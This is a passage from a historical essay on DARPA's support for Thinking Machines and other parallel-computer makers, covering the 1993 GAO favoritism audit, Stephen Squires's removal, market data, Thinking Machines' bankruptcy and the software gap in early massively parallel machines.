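This would have removed the opportunity for favoritism. Under GAO's proposal, DARPA would approve more machines but still decide which ones made the list. DARPA had just awarded MasPar, for example, what the interviewer described as a $20 million contract, and Squires said that he had long since begun funding companies besides Intel and Thinking Machines. Bell replied that the award merely allowed agencies to buy MasPar computers through DARPA. He called it "a testimony to idiocy" that they needed DARPA's help to buy what they wanted, and said that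 if DARPA was going to act as a purchasing agency, it should list every company.

Bell's plan would not have paid for the first Connection Machine, because in 1984 Thinking Machines had nothing for a scientist to buy. Bell himself approved of how DARPA had supported Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker, in the early 1980s. His argument is much stronger for the early 1990s, when several companies were selling parallel computers.

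He was also not a neutral witness, because he was a consultant for Kendall Square Research and said in the interview that he would help it and others to "kill" the government-backed companies in the marketplace. In a published reply, Intel called him a lobbyist for Kendall Square with an office at its headquarters. Intel also said it had installed nearly 400 systems, which would mean DARPA had placed only about one in nine.

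Danny Hillis, responding for Thinking Machines, wrote that the company's government research contracts had averaged about $2.3 million a year for ten years. He said almost all its other income came from sales, many of them won in hard competitions and followed by repeat orders. His figure amounts to about $23 million, so research contracts were a small part of Bell's total. It is also more than the known DARPA development contracts add up to, even with the higher price for the CM-5 contract, which makes that price a little more believable. But Hillis did not really answer Bell's complaint about taxpayers, because the main government customers he named (the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and classified projects) also spent public money.

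### The removal of Squires

Squires had the most to lose from the audit. He had designed the strategy behind the placements and, since June 1991, had headed DARPA's Computing Systems Technology Office, which ran the High Performance Computing program. Strategic Computing ended on June 30, 1993, six weeks after GAO published its findings, and Squires lost his post that August.

Roland and Shiman connect Squires's removal with the charges of favoritism. They write that DARPA's conduct "sure looked like picking winners and losers", and that even the new Clinton administration, which was friendlier to industry programs than Bush's had been, took this seriously. They add that Squires's goal since 1987 had been the fastest possible computer, but Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, were more interested in networks that would reach ordinary people. The audit may therefore have hastened a change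 that the administration wanted anyway. Roland and Shiman's list of DARPA staff shows Squires in office until September, when John Toole replaced him, so he probably learned of the decision in August.

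## What the support did to the market, the company and the technology

Squires's removal did not settle whether DARPA had distorted the market, propped up a company that could not survive on its own sales, or paid for machines that few people could program. Sales figures, the companies' later fortunes and a 1995 review of the federal computing initiative partly test each charge.

### Market shares and the fate of the rivals

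Intel held 34% of the world market for massively parallel computers and Thinking Machines held 33%, according to INPUT's *High-Performance Computing in the Federal Market* (1992), a guide for companies that sold to the government. INPUT put Intel's 1991 sales at $90 million. That implies a total market of about $265 million and Thinking Machines sales of roughly $87 million.

DARPA's placements were too small to explain these shares by themselves. The Intel and Thinking Machines computers that DARPA had placed by January 1993 cost about $56 million over seven years. Even if all of these sales had been made in 1991, and all would have gone to rivals without DARPA, the two companies would still have had about 46% of the market.

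The indirect effects are harder to measure. DARPA steered researchers toward the machines it had placed, and its approval may also have impressed other agencies. When INPUT asked federal agencies to name the leading makers of high-performance computers, all of them named Thinking Machines, 88% named Intel and 63% named Cray. Yet Cray had built 42% of the supercomputers installed worldwide, and Thinking Machines only 3%. DARPA's support probably contributed to the company's reputation among officials, as did the CM-5, which the company had announced the previous autumn.

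If DARPA's favor had decided which companies succeeded, Thinking Machines and Intel should have outperformed their rivals in the following years. An internal article by NSA staff from about 1995, since declassified, describes where the companies stood by then.

| Company | DARPA's support up to early 1993 | Position in about 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Development contracts, 24 placements | In bankruptcy proceedings |
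| Intel's supercomputer division | Development contracts, 44 placements | Never profitable; Intel's chip business covered its losses |
| Kendall Square Research | Upgrades to two machines | In bankruptcy proceedings |
| nCUBE | No development contract or major placement | Still a small supplier |
| MasPar | No development contract or major placement | Still a small supplier |

The favored companies did no better than the others. DARPA's choices may still have done harm, because a small company might never recover from losing its first few sales. But the whole market was shrinking. The NSA's staff counted sixteen American makers that had failed or left the field, besides the two in bankruptcy. Worldwide revenue from high-performance computers fell from $2.9 billion in 1992 to $2.3 billion in 1993, and sales of systems costing more than $10 million were falling by almost half each year.

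The article named only four companies with profits, a significant market share, fast machines and reasonable software: Cray, Convex, IBM and Silicon Graphics. Cray had no massively parallel computer to sell in 1992, but within a year of releasing one it was the world's leading supplier by revenue. The NSA depended on Cray's machines and wanted the government to keep buying them, so its staff were not neutral judges of the company's quality. Still, Cray could not have taken the lead so quickly if DARPA's placements had locked buyers into Intel and Thinking Machines.

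According to the background appendix to the National Academies' 1995 review, *The High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative*, Cray and Convex also complained that the government was hurting sales of vector supercomputers by promoting a technology that was not ready, and these complaints led to the GAO audit. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a longtime Cray customer, had ordered two CM-5s. But the appendix attributes the fall in vector sales partly to cheaper small computers and cuts in defense spending. Cray also still had government business. In May 1992 it won a $43 million contract from the Environmental Protection Agency, worth more than all 24 Connection Machine placements together.

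DARPA probably moved some sales from nCUBE, MasPar and others to its own contractors, but there is no good evidence that this determined whether any company succeeded or failed. A record of every sale, including which machines the buyer had tested first, would settle much of the argument, but GAO listed only the machines that DARPA had placed. GAO's auditors later told the review committee that DARPA had run the program "with propriety".

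### How much of the company's income came from DARPA

Thinking Machines was privately owned, so the figures for its finances come from two later accounts: Roland and Shiman, and Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, an article for the business magazine *Inc.*

| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | $45 million | $0.7 million profit |
| 1990 | About $65 million | About $1 million profit |
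| 1992 | $92 million | $17 million loss |
| 1993 | Below the 1992 peak | $20 million loss |

Thinking Machines made its first profit in 1989 and had its best year in 1990. In eleven years it spent $120 million of invested capital and made less than $2 million in profits.

The 24 placements brought in about $30 million between 1986 and January 1993. That is less than 15% of the company's revenue from 1989, 1990 and 1992 alone, which totaled $202 million. Taubes gives a much higher figure, writing that DARPA had subsidized about 24 machines by August 1991 and that the subsidies were worth $55 million, or 20% of everything the company had earned. GAO's list did not reach 24 until January 1993, and DARPA paid only $14.4 million of the cost. Taubes's total may include development contracts or purchases by other agencies, but he does not explain it.

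The placement total leaves out the development contracts. INPUT describes the contract behind the CM-5 as a five-year research contract for $12 million, or $2.4 million a year. The $2.24 million that Roland and Shiman give could well be a single year's payment.

It also leaves out the large purchases that federal laboratories made without DARPA's help. The Army's supercomputing center in Minneapolis had a 544-processor CM-5 that does not appear among DARPA's placements. At INPUT's list prices, a machine of that size would have cost between $16 million and $24 million, so that one sale may have been worth more than half as much as all the placements combined.

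DARPA's support mattered most at the beginning. Thinking Machines sold only seven CM-1s, and DARPA placed four of them. Without those sales and the development money, the company might not have lasted long enough to build the CM-2. By 1990 the company depended on the government as a whole much more than on DARPA. According to Roland and Shiman, businesses bought only about 10% of the 125 Connection Machines it sold.

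### Why Thinking Machines failed

The company filed for bankruptcy protection on August 17, 1994. The usual explanation at the time, according to Taubes, was the sudden cuts in science funding brought on by the end of the Cold War. He rejects this and blames the managers, especially Sheryl Handler, the chief executive. But he also says that the Bush administration, embarrassed by the *Wall Street Journal* article of August 1991, cut off DARPA's help, and that the company then had to sell its machines on their merits for the first time.

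GAO lists three CM-5 placements between November 1992 and January 1993, more than a year after the article, so the dates do not fit a cutoff in 1991. The two at NASA and the Naval Research Laboratory brought in about $9.5 million.

The company's revenue also peaked in 1992, the year after the supposed cutoff. Sales were about $27 million higher than in 1990, but if both accounts are right, costs had risen by about $45 million. Taubes says the CM-5 was not selling in 1992, which is hard to reconcile with record revenue unless the company was still filling older orders. Either way, Thinking Machines was losing a lot of money while DARPA was still arranging sales for it.

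Some of the extra cost came from rent and hiring. After the small profit of 1989, Handler signed a ten-year lease on the company's Cambridge offices for $6 million a year, more than eight times that profit. Thinking Machines paid about $37 a square foot, while Lotus, a successful software company almost across the street, paid $8. The company also hired another 120 people, bringing its staff to more than 400. Handler turned down offers to merge and decided not to take the company public, because she expected it to succeed alone with a computer that could perform a trillion operations per second.

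The lease hurt Thinking Machines more at the end, when Sun and IBM were interested in a partnership but neither wanted to take on the company's debts, which included $36 million in future rent.

Thinking Machines had trouble with its products too. Its managers argued for eighteen months before agreeing to build the CM-5 from standard microprocessors. The chips they chose were not ready in time, so the company shipped some of the first machines with older, slower ones. When the company announced the CM-5, the machine was slower than the CM-2. Large businesses were beginning to want parallel computers to search their customer records, and American Express had bought two Connection Machines. The company talked about setting up a business group but took years to turn to that market. Hillis later complained that there was more money in managing Wal-Mart's inventory than in studying the origins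 of the universe.

Taubes makes a good case against the managers, but DARPA had a part in some of the decisions he criticizes. He blames Hillis and Handler for designing the CM-1 for AI researchers, few of whom could afford it. Howard Resnikov, a research director who had wanted a more flexible machine, thought that choice set the company back three years in the wider market. Yet DARPA had ruled out floating-point arithmetic in the CM-1, and scientists would not buy a computer without it.

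DARPA may also have encouraged the pursuit of a trillion operations per second. Roland and Shiman suggest that Hillis was responding to pressure from Squires when he designed for maximum speed instead of for paying customers. INPUT estimated that a CM-5 fast enough to reach the goal would need 16,000 processors and cost more than $300 million, which exceeded DARPA's whole budget for high-performance computing in fiscal year 1993.

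The argument that funding cuts destroyed the company is weak for 1991 and 1992, when the federal computing initiative was growing, but more plausible for 1993 and 1994. After the audit, DARPA opened its placement program to all manufacturers and redirected it toward military uses, according to GAO's follow-up. Thinking Machines was already in trouble by then and had few commercial customers, so the loss of government orders could have caused its collapse. Confirming this would require the company's order book for those two years.

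### Whether the machines advanced parallel computing

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, made the strongest claim for DARPA's program in its 1995 review of the federal initiative, *Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative*. Its committee judged the initiative "generally successful so far" and credited the program with making parallel computing widely accepted as the practical way to build faster computers.

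The National Academies' appendix explains how government money could have done this. Few researchers worked on methods for parallel computers because they had none to use, and few laboratories bought the computers because the machines were of little use without suitable methods. Federal agencies broke this cycle by paying for machines that had almost no market and giving scientists access to them. In one case, researchers calculated the gravitational pull among a large number of bodies 445 times faster with 512 processors than with one, close to the best possible result.

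In November 1994 the computer scientist Borko Furht wrote that the market for massively parallel machines had collapsed and that researchers should stop designing software for them. The committee unanimously disagreed, pointing out that Silicon Graphics had sold more than 3,500 parallel computers since September 1993 and that IBM had 230 orders for a model announced in the summer of 1994.

Both sides had a point, because the machines that sold well in 1994 were quite different from the Connection Machine. The processors of the CM-1 and CM-2 worked in lockstep, so if one had extra work, the rest had to wait. The CM-5's processors could follow separate instructions, but programmers still had to organize the messages between them. The processors in Silicon Graphics machines shared one memory, and customers could run ordinary programs on a single processor at first and learn to use the others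 gradually.

Those machines had far fewer processors than a Connection Machine, and the NSA's staff noted that the design could not be extended to large numbers of processors. Their sales are therefore good evidence for parallel computing in general but weak evidence for DARPA's bet on thousands of processors.

Companies would probably have turned to parallel computing without DARPA, though perhaps later. By 1995 a mass-produced microprocessor was about a third as fast as one processor in Cray's C-90 supercomputer and sold for a few hundred dollars, so anyone who wanted a fast computer had an obvious reason to combine many chips. DARPA gave researchers several years of practice before the chips became that good. It also trained people who moved to other companies when Thinking Machines and Kendall Square failed, and the appendix counts their training as a benefit.

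### The software gap

The practice was hard to gain because the machines came with poor system software. GAO found that programmers often had to know how a particular machine arranged its memory and specify exactly how its processors exchanged data. They had few tools for finding mistakes. An error in one processor could spread to the others, and if it depended on timing, it might not recur the next time the program ran. A program written for one machine usually needed extensive changes to run on another.

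Users found ways around these problems. The head of AI at Thinking Machines told Taubes that many early customers did most of their work on the CM-2's floating-point processors, the most conventional part of its design, and ignored its 64,000 simple processors. Roland and Shiman add that many Connection Machines seem to have stood idle for lack of software.

GAO thought DARPA had put too much emphasis on hardware. DARPA's 1993 budget for the federal initiative included $119.5 million for computer systems and $49.7 million for advanced software and methods. The initiative as a whole had more for software than for systems, $332 million compared with $206.9 million. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, since other agencies were supposed to concentrate on applications and some of DARPA's systems money went to system software. DARPA officials said they were already funding most of the prominent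 researchers in the field.

GAO more specifically criticized DARPA for paying for early experiments with software but seldom for turning them into reliable products. With hardware, DARPA had supported the Connection Machine from a student's idea to a machine on sale. Squires had required contractors to supply system software with their computers, but the audit suggests that this achieved little. Software for parallel machines was also very difficult to write, so more money might not have closed the gap between software and hardware by 1993.

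Two years later the National Research Council still considered software the main obstacle. Its committee recommended that the federal initiative:

- keep funding research on software and methods for parallel computers;
- stop paying manufacturers to develop commercial hardware, unless an agency's work required something unusual;
- stop buying machines as an "industrial stimulus";
- treat a trillion operations per second as a direction for research and not as a goal to reach at any cost.

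The committee also wanted agencies to buy computers only for their own needs and to leave the choice to the laboratory wherever possible. Gordon Bell had proposed something close to this in 1993 because he thought the government should not have paid for the machines, whereas the committee thought the spending had done its job. According to the CRA, an association of computing researchers, the review argued that parallel hardware was now established and no longer needed this kind of help. The agencies had already begun to reduce both kinds of spending.

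### From machine intelligence to speed

Strategic Computing had promised intelligent machines, and Hillis had designed the Connection Machine for AI, but both gave up that aim within a few years. *Thinking Machines Corporation*, a student paper for an MIT course, traces the change in the company's publicity. Around 1986, Thinking Machines described itself as devoted to parallel processing and artificial intelligence. By 1989, its description mentioned business and science but not AI. Its early brochures advertised the CM-1 for understanding language and representing knowledge, while later ones showed drug design and oil exploration. Hillis told the students that he had built the CM-1 for AI researchers, but the main customers for the CM-2 were scientists and oil companies.

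Thinking Machines had a commercial reason to move from AI to scientific computing, because few AI laboratories had $5 million to spend. DARPA had no such reason, but Squires had been turning toward scientific computers since 1987. He later considered a second Strategic Computing program that would return to machine intelligence. DARPA chose high-performance computing instead and let the original program fade away, although funding continued under its name. In 1991 the agency put AI software and computer design into separate offices, undoing Robert Kahn's plan to advance them together.

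Strategic Computing produced some useful AI. Roland and Shiman report that its work on speech recognition and language met or exceeded its 1983 goals. A planning tool called DART helped organize military transport during the 1991 Gulf War, and people credited it with saving enough money to repay all the program's spending on AI. But computer vision and general-purpose expert systems, which were supposed to reason like human specialists, fell well short. DARPA canceled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant.

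Kahn had expected faster computers to make general machine intelligence possible, but Roland and Shiman conclude that AI researchers were unable to use the new machines to produce it. The successes in speech and planning are therefore a weak argument for the Connection Machine. A thousandfold increase in computing power could not help with vision when nobody knew how to write a program that reliably interpreted camera images.
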